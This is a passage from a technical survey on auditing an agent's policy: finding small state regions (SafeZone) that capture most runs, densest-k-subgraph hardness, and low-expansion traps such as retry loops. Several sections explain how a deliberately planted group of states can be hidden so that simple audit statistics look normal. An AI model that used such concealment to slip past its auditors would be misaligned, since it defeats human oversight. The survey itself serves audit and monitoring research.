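For the earlier policy with one hub, 100 endings and ten two-state routes, the best region at ρ = 0.3 has 62 states: the start state, all ten routes, the hub and 40 of the endings. The linear program assigns 1 to the start state and each route state, and 0.4 to the hub and each ending, for a sum of 61.4. A threshold of 1/2 keeps only the 21 states in the start and routes, and half the runs escape, more than the target of 30 percent. A threshold of 0.4 or less keeps all 122 states, almost twice as many as necessary.

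Neither result is very good, but the linear program is still useful to the auditor. Its minimum of 61.4 proves that no region with fewer than 62 states meets the target on these runs, so the auditor can see how far any proposed region is from the best one. The region of 21 states is also a good starting point, because adding the hub and any 40 endings turns it into the best region.

### Charging a price for each state

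An auditor can also get this guarantee without a linear program, by charging a price for each state instead of fixing a size or an escape bound. If μ is the price, the task is to minimize

Δ(F) + μ|F|

over all regions F, where Δ(F) is the share of recorded runs that escape. Unlike SafeZone, this problem has an exact solution in polynomial time. It is an instance of the minimum-cut problem, which asks for the cheapest set of links whose removal separates two points of a network. The construction is another textbook argument, which engineers use to choose among projects that share equipment.

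The network has a source, a sink, one node for each of the m recorded runs and one for each state that occurs in them. A link of capacity 1/m connects the source to each run, a link of infinite capacity connects each run to each of its states, and a link of capacity μ connects each state to the sink. Separating the source from the sink therefore requires, for each run, cutting either the link from the source, which lets the run escape, or the links from all its states to the sink, which includes those states in F. A state that belongs to several runs adds μ only once, so the total capacity of the cut is exactly Δ(F) + μ|F|.

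Comparing the result with the best region F* gives the guarantee. The cut is the cheapest one, so Δ(F) + μ|F| is at most ρ + μk*. If the price is ρ/k*, dividing by ρ gives

|F|/k* + Δ(F)/ρ ≤ 2,

which is the same bound as from the best threshold.

The auditor usually doesn't know k* and so can't compute this penalty per state, but can try all values instead. As the penalty falls, the region only gains states, so the number of different regions is at most the number of states. The smallest of these regions with an escape probability of at most 2ρ has at most 2k* states. *A Fast Parametric Maximum Flow Algorithm and Applications* covers networks of this kind, whose capacities depend on a single parameter, and shows how to find the parameter value at which the cut meets a side condition. Research on the problem continues, for example in *A Simpler Approach for Monotone Parametric Minimum Cut*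 (2024).

In the policy with the hub, each route captures 5 percent of the runs with two states, or 2.5 percent per state. The hub and its endings capture 50 percent with 101 states, or about 0.5 percent per state. If the penalty per state lies between these figures, the cut selects all ten routes and nothing else. If the penalty is below both, the cut selects everything. No penalty makes it return the best region of 62 states, or a region of 11 states with five complete routes. The penalty problem can therefore be easy even though SafeZone is hard, because the auditor can set only the penalty, and there may be no penalty that produces a region of the size they want.

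If every run has just two states, the states are the vertices of a graph and the runs are its edges. The method then becomes an algorithm that Andrew Goldberg published in 1984 for finding the densest subgraph, the set of vertices with the most edges per vertex among them. For a given threshold, a minimum cut determines whether any set of vertices has a density above it. Repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds soon identifies the densest set. For example, a graph might have five vertices that are all neighbors, which gives ten edges, and a tail of ten more vertices with ten more edges. The whole graph has 1.33 edges per vertex. The five vertices have a density of 2, so at a threshold of 1.5 the minimum cut shows that the maximum is higher. At a threshold of 2.1 it finds no denser set, and the search ends at 2.

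*The Densest k-Subhypergraph Problem* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and colleagues, 2016) extends this to sets of any size, and so to runs with any number of states. It gives two algorithms, one based on network flow and the other on linear programming. An auditor could use either to find the region that contains the most runs per state. But that region may be much too small to hold most runs. For example, it could be a single state where 3 percent of all runs begin and end.

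The cut needs more memory than Finding SafeZone because it works on all the recorded runs at once, while Finding SafeZone can discard each run after reading it. The formula for a single batch requires about 69 million runs for the estimates to hold for every region of up to 250 states among a million, with ε = 0.005 and 99 percent confidence. With 300 states per run, the network for the cut could have 20 billion links. Finding SafeZone may use a similar number of runs, 57 million, for its checks. Sharper bounds for rare events would reduce both run counts.

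### Whether better factors are possible

Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a fast method can improve on their factors or whether doing so is NP-hard. The question appears to remain open for Markov chains. But results on related problems suggest that relaxing only one of the two measures makes the task much harder than relaxing both.

If the auditor keeps the escape bound fixed and relaxes only the size, the task on a batch of runs is to choose a given number of them that together visit as few states as possible. Chlamtáč and colleagues proved that a fast method can find a region at most 2√m times the smallest possible size, where m is the number of runs. The method repeatedly takes the collection of runs with the fewest states per run until the region holds almost enough runs, then adds the shortest of those remaining. *Minimizing the Union* (Chlamtáč, Dinitz and Makarychev, 2016) improved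 the factor to about the fourth root of m. For 10,000 runs, this reduces the factor from 200 to 10, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The paper also showed that no fast method does substantially better if, as conjectured, dense clusters hidden in random collections of sets are hard to detect. If the auditor also relaxes the escape bound, a factor of two on size is possible.

The problem is also hard in the opposite case, in which the size is fixed at k* and only the escape probability may grow. In *Inapproximability of Maximum Biclique Problems, Minimum k-Cut and Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph*, Manurangsi (2017) proved a hardness result for collections of sets over n elements. If the small-set expansion hypothesis is true, it is NP-hard to distinguish a collection in which some half of the elements contains almost half of the sets from one in which every half contains almost none.

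This result applies to SafeZone if we treat each set as a possible run. Suppose that 98 percent of runs visit only one common state, and the other 2 percent are equally likely to be any of the sets. In the first situation, the common state and a well-chosen half of the elements form a region with an escape probability of about 1 percent. In the second, every region of that size has an escape probability of almost 2 percent. A fast method that always found a region of size k* with an escape probability of at most 1.9ρ would therefore distinguish the two situations.

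The argument has two gaps. It allows any distribution over runs, but a Markov chain's next step depends only on its present state, so the chain can't generally produce an arbitrary collection of sets. The argument also covers only regions of size k*, so it doesn't rule out a method that achieves, say, 1.5 on both measures. The small-set expansion hypothesis is itself an assumption. It implies the unique games conjecture, but the converse isn't known to hold, so OpenAI's proof of that conjecture, which the blog Computational Complexity reported in *Open No More*, does not establish the hypothesis.

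A related problem is to find the densest subgraph with at least k vertices. Fast algorithms achieve a factor of two, and Manurangsi proved that, under the same hypothesis, achieving any smaller constant factor is NP-hard. This makes it plausible that SafeZone has a similar barrier, but it isn't a proof.

### Experiments

Cohen and colleagues tested Finding SafeZone on their 30 by 30 grid, using 2,000 runs of up to 300 steps each, then measured coverage on 2,000 more runs. For the policy that goes right first and then up, they report that 250 of the 900 squares captured more than 80 percent of runs. Finding SafeZone did better than both the greedy choice of the most-visited squares and the union of sampled runs, most clearly for small regions. With 60 squares, the greedy choice captured no runs, while Finding SafeZone captured some by selecting a few complete paths.

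This is weak evidence about how the algorithm would perform on a real policy. Cohen and colleagues offer the experiment mainly as an aid to intuition. It involves one small grid and two hand-written policies, and for the policy that returns to the middle row first, all three methods did well. The experiment also compares the algorithm only with simple methods, not with linear programming or minimum cuts, and without the optimal size, k*, one can't say how close the algorithm came to it. With 2,000 test runs, each coverage figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points at 95 percent confidence, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

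The policy that returns to the middle row needs fewer squares than the other for the same coverage, but it takes more steps to reach the goal. This is partly because a downward drift has no effect in the bottom row. The faster policy stays in that row until it reaches the right-hand edge, while the slower one keeps moving up and drifting back. A developer who wants a policy that is easy to audit may therefore have to accept slightly worse performance. Cohen and colleagues suggest that future work search for policies with a small SafeZone.

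Funke and colleagues ran model-checking experiments on larger and more realistic chains, including a file-transfer protocol with 15,875 states. They first tried to find the smallest set exactly, using integer programs, which are linear programs whose variables must be whole numbers. Almost none finished within 30 minutes. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) still uses integer programs for a version of the exact problem with several goals at once.

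The faster method solves an ordinary linear program twice. After the first solution, it gives each state a penalty inversely proportional to the value the state received, so the second solution tends to drop states with small values. Further rounds brought little improvement. The running time did not depend on how much probability the set had to preserve, whereas an existing tool that adds one path at a time became much slower as that target rose. On a model of a protocol for anonymous web browsing, fairly small sets preserved most of the probability of reaching the goal. In most of the larger decision problems tested, the sets were at least as small as the best that the integer programs had found when time ran out. The method has no proven approximation factor, but an auditor can check its output by computing the escape probability of the region it returns.

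## Capturing the most behavior with a fixed number of states

An auditor who can inspect only k states will want the k that capture the most runs. This reverses the SafeZone problem by fixing the number of states and maximizing the share of runs captured. A fast exact method for either problem would also solve the other, but approximate methods don't carry over. If the best k states capture most runs, the methods of the last section still give a useful region. If they capture only a small share, as with a rare routine hidden in ordinary behavior, the auditor faces the densest-k-subgraph problem. The best known fast algorithm for that problem can miss the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of states.

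### Runs that trace random edges

Take a graph with m edges and let every run have two steps. From the start state, the agent moves to vertex u with probability deg(u)/(2m), where deg(u) is the number of u's neighbors. It then moves to one of those neighbors, all equally likely. The probability that a run goes first to u and then to its neighbor v is

deg(u)/(2m) · 1/deg(u) = 1/(2m).

The opposite direction has the same probability, so a run traces each edge with probability 1/m. A region consisting of the start state and a set S of k vertices captures a share e(S)/m of runs, where e(S) is the number of edges with both ends in S. Maximizing this share is exactly the densest-k-subgraph problem, and any approximation factor for one problem also holds for the other.

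Conversely, any policy with two-step runs defines a weighted graph. The weight of a pair of states is the probability that a run visits both, in either order. A run that visits only one state besides the start adds its probability to that state's vertex. Longer runs make the problem no easier. A run of ten states counts only if all ten are in the region, so this is the hypergraph version of the problem that Chlamtáč and colleagues studied.

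### When the best region captures little

Suppose a graph has 2,000 vertices and 10,000 edges, and 20 of the vertices are all neighbors of one another. These 20 contain 190 edges, so they capture 1.9 percent of runs and have an escape probability of 0.981. The factor-two algorithm of the last section only guarantees an escape probability of at most 1.962, which even the start state alone satisfies, since no probability exceeds one. Any factor above 1.02 on the escape probability guarantees nothing here, whereas a factor of two on captured mass would guarantee 95 edges.

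Doubling the budget doesn't help much either. If a method found 40 vertices that contain 190 edges, a random half of them would keep each edge with probability (20 · 19)/(40 · 39), or about 0.24. Repeatedly dropping the vertex with the fewest remaining edges at least matches the random average, so the auditor would end up with 20 vertices and at least 47 edges. A method allowed 2k states can therefore capture only about four times as many edges as one limited to k.

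The price method shows how the guarantee deteriorates as the captured share shrinks. Suppose the best k states capture a share c of two-step runs, and charge a price of c/(2k) for each state. The best region's captured share minus its total price is c − c/2 = c/2. A minimum cut finds the region for which this difference is largest, so its difference is at least c/2. Since no region captures more than all runs, its total price is at most 1 − c/2, which pays for (2/c − 1)k states. Dropping the least useful states until k remain leaves a captured share of at least about

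c²/(2 − c)².

This guarantees 67 percent of runs when c is 90 percent, 11 percent when c is 50 percent, and 0.28 percent when c is 10 percent. In the graph with 10,000 edges, the guarantee is less than one edge, although any 20 connected vertices contain at least 19 edges.

The auditor thus loses at most a factor of 4/c, which is bounded by a constant as long as c stays above some fixed level. Any proof that no constant factor is possible must therefore involve regions whose share of the runs shrinks toward zero. Nobody knows how to approximate the captured mass when it is small, although a small missed mass is easy to approximate.

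### Log-density and the fourth root of n

One simple method picks any k/2 edges and keeps the vertices they touch. There are at most k of these, and they average about one neighbor within the set. The best set averages at most k − 1, so this method comes within a factor of k of the best. A second method takes the k/2 vertices with the most neighbors and adds the k/2 vertices with the most links to them, which comes within a factor on the order of n/k. The better of the two results is always within a factor of about √n, or 1,000 for a million states.

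*Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) reduced the factor to n^(1/4+ε) for any ε > 0. For a million states, this is about 32, ignoring ε and constants. The October 28, 2026 revision of *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) still gives n^(1/4+ε) as the best known factor.

The log-density of a graph with n vertices and average degree D is log D / log n, the power to which you raise n to get D. Suppose a random graph has a million vertices and average degree 100, so its log-density is 1/3. Someone has arranged 1,000 of the vertices so that each has 50 of its 100 neighbors within the group. Counting neighbors doesn't reveal the group, because its members have as many as everyone else. But the group's log-density is log 50 / log 1,000, about 0.57.

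Counting shared neighbors does reveal the group. Two ordinary vertices share 100 · 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 neighbors on average, while two members of the group share about 50 · 50 / 1,000 = 2.5. Of the 500 billion pairs of vertices in the graph, fewer than one should share five or more neighbors by chance, but about 54,000 pairs within the group do.

This test works because one log-density is below one half and the other is above it. For other log-densities, the algorithm uses larger tree-shaped patterns, fixing the leaves and counting the ways to fill in the rest. With a suitable pattern, this count is low for every choice of leaves in a random graph but high for some choices in a group of higher log-density. The patterns grow as the two log-densities get closer, and the running time is n^(O(1/ε)). For graphs that aren't random, the algorithm builds the pattern one vertex at a time and looks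 for a dense subgraph among the vertices it reaches at each stage.

The fourth root comes from the case where the log-densities are equal and these counts no longer help. If both are α, a hidden group of k vertices has an internal degree of k^α. A typical set of k vertices in the random graph has an internal degree of k · n^(α−1), and the auditor can always get at least about one. The hidden group is therefore better by a factor of

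min( k^α, (n/k)^(1−α) ),

which is largest for k = √n and α = 1/2, where it equals n^(1/4).

In a graph with a million states and an average degree of 1,000, this worst case is a group of 1,000 states that each have about 32 neighbors in the group. A typical set of 1,000 states has an average of one neighbor per state within the set. The group contains about 16,000 of the graph's 500 million edges, so it captures about one run in 31,000.

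The guarantee is also trivial for small groups. Any connected set of k vertices has at least k − 1 edges. If k vertices form a clique, the guarantee is their k(k − 1)/2 edges divided by n^(1/4), which is less than k − 1 unless k is at least 2n^(1/4), or 64 vertices in a graph of a million. For the 20 linked vertices among 2,000, the guarantee is about 28 edges, not much more than the minimum of 19 for a connected set.

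The problem is easier when the graph contains a hidden clique, and Uriel Feige and Michael Seltser found a different method for this special case. It returns k vertices with at least a 1 − ε share of all possible links between them. *Hardness of Approximation of (Multi-)LCS over Small Alphabet* (2020) gives its running time as n^(O((1 + log(n/k))/ε)).

An algorithm that guesses members of the clique gives a bound of this form. If some member is linked to less than a fraction 1 − ε of the remaining candidates, the algorithm guesses it and keeps only its neighbors. Each such guess removes at least about a fraction ε of the candidates, so there can't be very many of them. Once no such member remains, the algorithm discards every candidate with too few links. The candidates that remain are so densely linked that an average set of k of them is good enough.

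The same idea takes less time when a weaker approximation is enough. Manurangsi notes that it finds a solution within a factor n^ε in time n^(O(1/ε)). For a clique of 100 among a million vertices, getting within a factor of 100 requires guessing at most two vertices, or trying 10¹² combinations. Getting within a factor of 4 may require guessing six vertices, or trying 10³⁶ combinations. As far as this argument shows, capturing 90 percent of the links could require guessing the whole clique.

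### Evidence that better factors are impossible

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds the best k vertices, but nobody has shown that this assumption also rules out good approximations. According to *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026), even approximating the optimum within a factor of 1.001 is not known to be NP-hard. All the evidence against good approximations relies on other assumptions.

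Manurangsi reviews the older results on densest-k-subgraph. Subhash Khot proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within some factor slightly above 1 unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in time 2^(n^ε) for arbitrarily small ε. Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer ruled out every constant factor under a stronger form of the unique games conjecture, which adds a small-set expansion condition. The ordinary conjecture, which OpenAI has proved, is not known to imply any hardness result for densest-k-subgraph.

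Planted cliques provide other evidence that densest-k-subgraph is hard to approximate. Suppose a graph has n = 1,000,000 vertices, each pair is linked with probability one half, and all the missing links among 100 chosen vertices are then added. The largest clique that arises by chance has about 33 vertices, so the planted one is unique. But known polynomial-time algorithms can find a planted clique only if its size is at least on the order of √n, here 1,000 vertices. Noga Alon and colleagues proved that if cliques well below this size are impossible to detect in polynomial time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate densest-k-subgraph within any constant factor.

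Under a stronger hypothesis, finding the planted clique takes about n^(log n) time. *Approximation and Hardness for the Data Validation Problem* (Tinguely and van der Heijden, 2026) cites a consequence for graphs that contain a clique of k vertices. No algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n, however it depends on k, can guarantee a density that falls more slowly than 1/k. Any connected set of k vertices already has a density of at least 2/k, so under this hypothesis an efficient search can guarantee almost no improvement.

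Planted cliques are a useful model for an auditor because someone may have hidden the region on purpose. But Braverman, Ko and colleagues caution in *ETH Hardness for Densest-k-Subgraph with Perfect Completeness* (2015) that many random instances of hard problems are tractable, and existing techniques can't prove planted clique hard for algorithms in general. Researchers have proved unconditional limits only for restricted families of algorithms, such as those based on sum-of-squares relaxations.

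### From satisfiability to dense subgraphs

The strongest worst-case results for approximation start from 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to satisfy every clause, where a clause is a condition on at most three of the variables. A standard preparatory step transforms unsatisfiable formulas so that every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses.

Manurangsi then turns the formula into a graph. Each vertex is a choice of ℓ variables and a value for each. Two vertices are neighbors if they agree on the variables they share and together violate no clause. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the vertices that agree with it form a clique. For example, with four variables and ℓ = 2, the graph has 24 vertices, and each satisfying assignment gives a clique of six.

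If the formula is unsatisfiable, every set of that many vertices is sparse, for a reason similar to the birthday paradox. Two large partial assignments usually share many variables and jointly cover many clauses, so a set chosen to avoid violations will contain many pairs that conflict.

The graph is much larger than the formula, but if ℓ is n^(1−γ) for a small γ, the graph has only about 2^(n^(1−γ)) vertices, apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm that distinguished the two cases would therefore solve 3-SAT in considerably less than 2ⁿ time. The original version of the paper concluded that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c) for some constant c.

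Braverman and colleagues had used a similar graph with ℓ close to √n. They proved under the same hypothesis that it takes about n^(log n) time to distinguish a graph with a k-clique from one in which every set of k vertices has density at most 1 − ε. This bound nearly matches the running time of Feige and Seltser's algorithm.

### The refutation of October 26, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, 2026. OpenAI's preprint is *The Exponential Time Hypothesis Is False*, and Anthropic's is *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites both, and also cites a third refutation, from November, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which uses more elementary methods.

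As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic run in time

2^( O(n · log log n / √(log n)) ),

and count all satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there is one. The hypothesis said that the exponent must be at least some fixed fraction of n. Here the fraction is of the order of log log n / √(log n), which tends to zero as n grows, but very slowly. If the constant hidden in the O(·) were 1, and with logarithms to base 2, it would still be 0.75 for 2⁶⁴ variables and 0.31 for 2¹⁰²⁴.

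The algorithms are useless in practice, so an auditor can't solve any densest-k-subgraph problem faster than before. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) lowers the threshold for Anthropic's approach, but estimates that no algorithm of the same type gains anything below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

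The refutation removes the premise of both hardness theorems, but slightly weaker versions follow from a weaker assumption, which Manurangsi calls the Almost-Exponential Time Hypothesis, or Almost-ETH. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−γ)) for any constant γ > 0. Refuting it would require lowering the power of n in the exponent, for example from n to n^0.99. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) confirms that the new algorithms do not lower this power by any constant amount. Brunner and colleagues proved that Almost-ETH is equivalent to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, nine years before the exponential time hypothesis.

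Under Almost-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates densest-k-subgraph within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. This factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The theorem of Braverman and colleagues still holds under this assumption, with a time of n^((log n)^(1−δ)), for any constant δ > 0, instead of about n^(log n).

These bounds hold only for sufficiently large graphs, and the required size can be enormous. For ε = 0.1, the factor 2^((log n)^0.9) is larger than n^(1/4) until n exceeds about 2^(1,000,000). The theorem can't apply to smaller graphs, because it would contradict the algorithm of Bhaskara and colleagues. For an auditor working with a million states, these results are evidence that no method works well in general, but they don't provide a numerical limit.

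Almost-ETH may also turn out to be false. The exponential time hypothesis stood for 27 years, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss what to assume if its replacement fails too. *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds under Almost ETH for Approximating Euclidean k-means* (Karthik and Minzer, 2026) refutes another recent assumption, this one about graphs, in the range that an earlier proof about clustering needed, then repairs the proof using Almost-ETH.

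Manurangsi points out that an algorithm solving 3-SAT with m clauses in about 2^(m^(3/4)) time would remove the basis for his own factor for densest-k-subgraph. It would not affect Braverman and colleagues' finding that some constant factor is out of reach, which only requires that no algorithm solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√m) time.

| Assumption | Factor it rules out for polynomial-time algorithms | Status in December 2026 |
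|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Exact solution only | Open |
| No randomized algorithms for NP in time 2^(n^ε) for arbitrarily small ε | Some constant slightly above 1 | Open |
| Unique games conjecture with small-set expansion | Every constant | Open; the ordinary conjecture is proved |
| Planted cliques are undetectable in polynomial time | Every constant | Open |
| Exponential time hypothesis | n^(1/(log log n)^c) | Refuted |
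| Almost-ETH | 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) | Open |

The results of 2026 leave open how well densest-k-subgraph itself can be approximated. In November, Tinguely and van der Heijden still cited Manurangsi's bound as the sharpest known. Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm with an approximation factor of, say, n^0.01. Manurangsi suggests that ruling out a factor of some fixed power of n may first require proving the sliding scale conjecture, which has been open since 1993 and concerns another central problem in the field.

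### Dividing an audit budget

Densest-k-subgraph also arises when an auditor must divide a limited number of checks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, consider audits of people who try to deceive a classifier, such as loan applicants who inflate their income or assets. The lender decides how often to check each kind of claim, subject to a limit on the total checking rate.

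In their hardness proof, each type of applicant can fake either of two documents and gives up only if the chance of detection is at least one half for both. The documents are the vertices of a graph, and the types of applicant are its edges. A budget of k/2 lets the lender check k documents at a rate of one half, which deters exactly the types whose two documents are both among the k. The best plan is therefore to check the densest set of k vertices. With ten documents and a budget of 2, for example, the lender can deter up to six types by checking four documents at a rate of one half, but deters nobody by checking all ten at a rate of 0.2.

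One of the paper's two results on approximation relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which was refuted about five weeks after the paper's date of September 22, 2026. The reduction preserves the optimal value exactly, so Manurangsi's revised bound can replace the original one. Under Almost-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of 2^((log m)^(1−ε)), where m is the number of kinds of claim. The other result, which needs no change, is that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the optimum unless NP has subexponential randomized algorithms.

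Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found easy versions of the problem. If there are only a few kinds of claim, a computer can find the best plan exactly. If each check has a cost and there is no cap on the total, the problem takes polynomial time and, for the instances in the hardness proof, becomes a minimum cut. The same is true when an auditor of a policy pays for each state instead of having a fixed number of states. An organization that can extend its audit budget at a known cost therefore has an easier problem than one with a hard limit. But this applies only if the lender counts deterred applicants. If the lender also counts applicants who get caught in full, the argument fails, and the difficulty of the capped problem is unknown.

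Tinguely and van der Heijden found the same obstacle in project planning. A planner has a list of rules about which task must come before which and suspects that some are unnecessary. The planner can make at most T checks, and can check a rule only if the other remaining rules don't already imply it. The planner may therefore have to remove several worthless rules before being able to check a valuable one. Densest-k-subgraph reduces to this problem with a loss of a factor of about four, which comes from cutting a set of up to 2k vertices down to k.

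An algorithm with a factor of 2T also exists for the case where the planner knows in advance which checks will succeed. If all valuable rules are worth the same, T checks can earn at most T rewards, so this factor guarantees only a single success.

### Bad assets hidden in derivatives

A seller can also use the difficulty of densest-k-subgraph to hide bad assets from buyers. Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge (2010), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, study a bank that bundles assets into derivatives and knows which assets are bad. They show that bundling can worsen uninformed buyers' disadvantage if the bank chooses which assets go into which derivative, although standard economic theory says bundling should protect these buyers because the bad assets average out.

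Suppose a bank has 10,000 assets, 100 of them bad, and builds 1,000 derivatives of 100 assets each, with every asset in ten derivatives. If the bank assigns assets at random, a derivative contains one bad asset on average. A dishonest bank could instead put ten bad assets into each of 30 derivatives and spread the bad assets' remaining places over the other 970. If ten bad assets make a derivative fail, the bank can charge the ordinary price for 30 derivatives that are almost sure to fail.

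The buyers can see the whole assignment but not which assets are bad. To discover the fraud, they would have to find a planted dense subgraph, here a set of 30 derivatives and 100 assets with unusually many links between them. Counting the links of each asset or derivative doesn't help, because the counts are the same as in an honest assignment. Comparing pairs of derivatives helps little. Two rigged derivatives share fewer than two assets on average and two honest ones share about 0.9, but about 23 percent of honest pairs share two or more.

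The argument depends on an assumption about random graphs with planted dense subgraphs, so refuting the exponential time hypothesis wouldn't affect it. Proving that densest-k-subgraph is NP-hard to approximate wouldn't establish the assumption either, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. The example shows that full access to a policy's transition table may not be enough for an auditor to find a planted group of states. Someone who planted the group knows where it is and can adjust the rest of the policy so that simple statistics look normal.

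### Graphs that are easier than the worst case

Many graphs are far easier than the theory's worst cases, and an auditor can sometimes prove this for a particular graph. A graph's adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbors and a 0 elsewhere. A computer can quickly find the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. The average internal degree of any set of vertices is at most λ, so no k vertices contain more than kλ/2 edges.

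In the graph with 2,000 vertices and 10,000 edges, λ is about 19.5 if the edges outside the group of 20 are random. No 20 vertices can then have more than about 195 edges among them, so the hidden group, with 190, is within 3 percent of the best possible. The group's members have by far the largest entries in the corresponding eigenvector, so the auditor can find them easily without trying all of the roughly 4 × 10⁴⁷ sets of 20 vertices.

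Papailiopoulos, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2014) extended this approach in *Finding Dense Subgraphs via Low-Rank Bilinear Optimization*. They approximate the adjacency matrix by the part that belongs to its few largest eigenvalues. For such a low-rank matrix, the number of sets that could be optimal grows only polynomially with the number of vertices, so an algorithm can examine them all. The size of the omitted eigenvalues limits the error. On most of the real graphs they tested, the largest of which had billions of edges, this error bound proved that the density found was at least 70 percent of the optimum. By comparison, an approximation factor of n^(1/4) guarantees about 3 percent for a graph with a million vertices.

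These experiments did not include graphs built from a trained policy's runs. Such graphs may well have a few dominant eigenvalues if the policy follows a small number of routines, but this would have to be measured for each policy. A matrix of pairs also loses information about runs of more than two steps, because every pair of states in a run can lie inside some region that captures many other runs even when no region of the permitted size contains the whole run.

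The method also helps little with the hardest planted groups. In the earlier example, 1,000 states have 32 internal neighbors each, in a random graph of a million states with average degree 1,000. Randomness alone produces eigenvalues of up to about 2√1,000, or 63, so the group's contribution of about 32 does not stand out. An auditor can use the eigenvalues to prove that no 1,000 states contain more than about 32,000 edges, while a typical set contains 500 and the hidden group 16,000. An auditor who found only a typical set could therefore prove that it has at least 1.6 percent of the optimal number of edges, and would get nearly the same figure whether or not the group was there.

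## Finding regions the policy enters and rarely leaves

A region can matter to an auditor even if few runs enter it. A software agent might fall into a loop of failed retries once in several hundred runs and then stay there for a thousand steps. A SafeZone or the k states that capture the most runs may leave out this loop, because both depend on the share of whole runs. The auditor needs to know how likely the policy is to leave the region once inside. Fast algorithms can find small regions that the policy almost never leaves. Finding small regions that it leaves more often is NP-hard if the small-set expansion hypothesis is true. That hypothesis was still open in December 2026, although OpenAI had proved the related unique games conjecture.

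### Expansion

Suppose the policy runs indefinitely, and let w(s) be the long-run share of its steps that it spends in state s. The relative size δ of a region S is the sum of these shares over its states, w(S). Its expansion is

φ(S) = Σ w(s)/w(S) · P(s, outside S),

where the sum runs over the states s in S. This is the probability that the next step leaves S, if the present state is a random one from S, drawn in proportion to w.

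If a policy's runs end, the auditor can restart the agent from s₀ with probability 1 − γ after each step. The long-run share of steps spent in each state then equals that state's discounted occupancy. A restart counts as an exit from any region that doesn't contain s₀, so with γ = 0.999 every such region has an expansion of at least 0.001. The auditor should choose γ so that restarts are rarer than the exits of interest.

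Suppose an agent enters its retry loop once in 100,000 steps and takes 1,000 steps on average to get out. The loop has a relative size of 1 percent and an expansion of 0.001. A test run of 300 steps that starts outside the loop has about a 0.3 percent chance of entering it, so a SafeZone with an escape bound of 1 percent can omit the whole loop.

The average visit to S lasts 1/φ(S) steps, because the policy spends a share w(S) of its steps inside S and makes w(S)·φ(S) exits per step. But individual visits can be much shorter or longer than the average. If 99 percent of visits last one step and the rest last 9,901 steps, the average is 100 steps and the expansion φ(S) is 0.01.

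The search also needs a size limit, since the set of all states has zero expansion. The auditor's problem is to find the region with the lowest expansion among those of relative size at most δ.

### How long a run stays

Low expansion guarantees that a run from a typical state stays for a while. Draw the start from S in proportion to w. Without the condition that the run starts in S, the chain would be in state s with probability w(s) at every step. Conditioning on an event of probability w(S) can raise this to at most w(s)/w(S). The probability that any particular step crosses from S to the outside is therefore at most

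Σ w(s)/w(S) · P(s, outside S) = φ.

Over t steps these probabilities add up to at most tφ, so the run stays in S for all t steps with probability at least 1 − tφ.

For φ = 0.01 and t = 20, this guarantees that at least 80 percent of runs stay in the region. Exactly 80 percent stay if the region is a corridor of 100 states that the agent walks through in order, because only runs that start in the last 20 states leave within 20 steps. If the agent instead has a 1 percent chance of leaving at every step, 81.8 percent stay. The bound guarantees nothing from t = 1/φ onward, which is 100 steps here. By then every run has left the corridor, but 36.6 percent of runs are still in the region if the chance of leaving is constant.

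The guarantee is also an average over starting states, and the states where runs enter a region may not be typical of it. For at least half of the region, measured by w, a run starting there stays with probability at least 1 − 2tφ, or 60 percent in the example. But a run that enters at the edge may leave immediately. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a trap is should therefore also measure how long runs stay when started from the states where logged runs enter it.

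Measuring the expansion φ of a proposed region is straightforward. To estimate φ with a typical error of 10 percent, the auditor needs to observe about 100 exits, which takes about 100/φ steps inside the region. For φ = 0.001, that is 100,000 steps.

### The small-set expansion hypothesis

Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed the hypothesis in 2010. It concerns graphs in which every vertex has the same number of neighbors, so a random walk spends equal time at every vertex. For every η > 0, according to the hypothesis, there is a δ > 0 such that it is NP-hard to distinguish these two cases:

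- Some set containing a fraction δ of the vertices has an expansion of at most η.
- Every set containing a fraction δ of the vertices has an expansion of at least 1 − η.

A random walk on a graph is a Markov chain that a policy can produce, so the hypothesis applies directly to audits. When η = 0.01, one kind of policy has a region of relative size δ that it leaves with probability at most 1 percent per step, so at least 80 percent of runs that start from typical states in the region stay there for 20 steps. The other kind leaves every region of that size with probability at least 99 percent per step. If the hypothesis is true and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell the two kinds apart, even with the full transition table.

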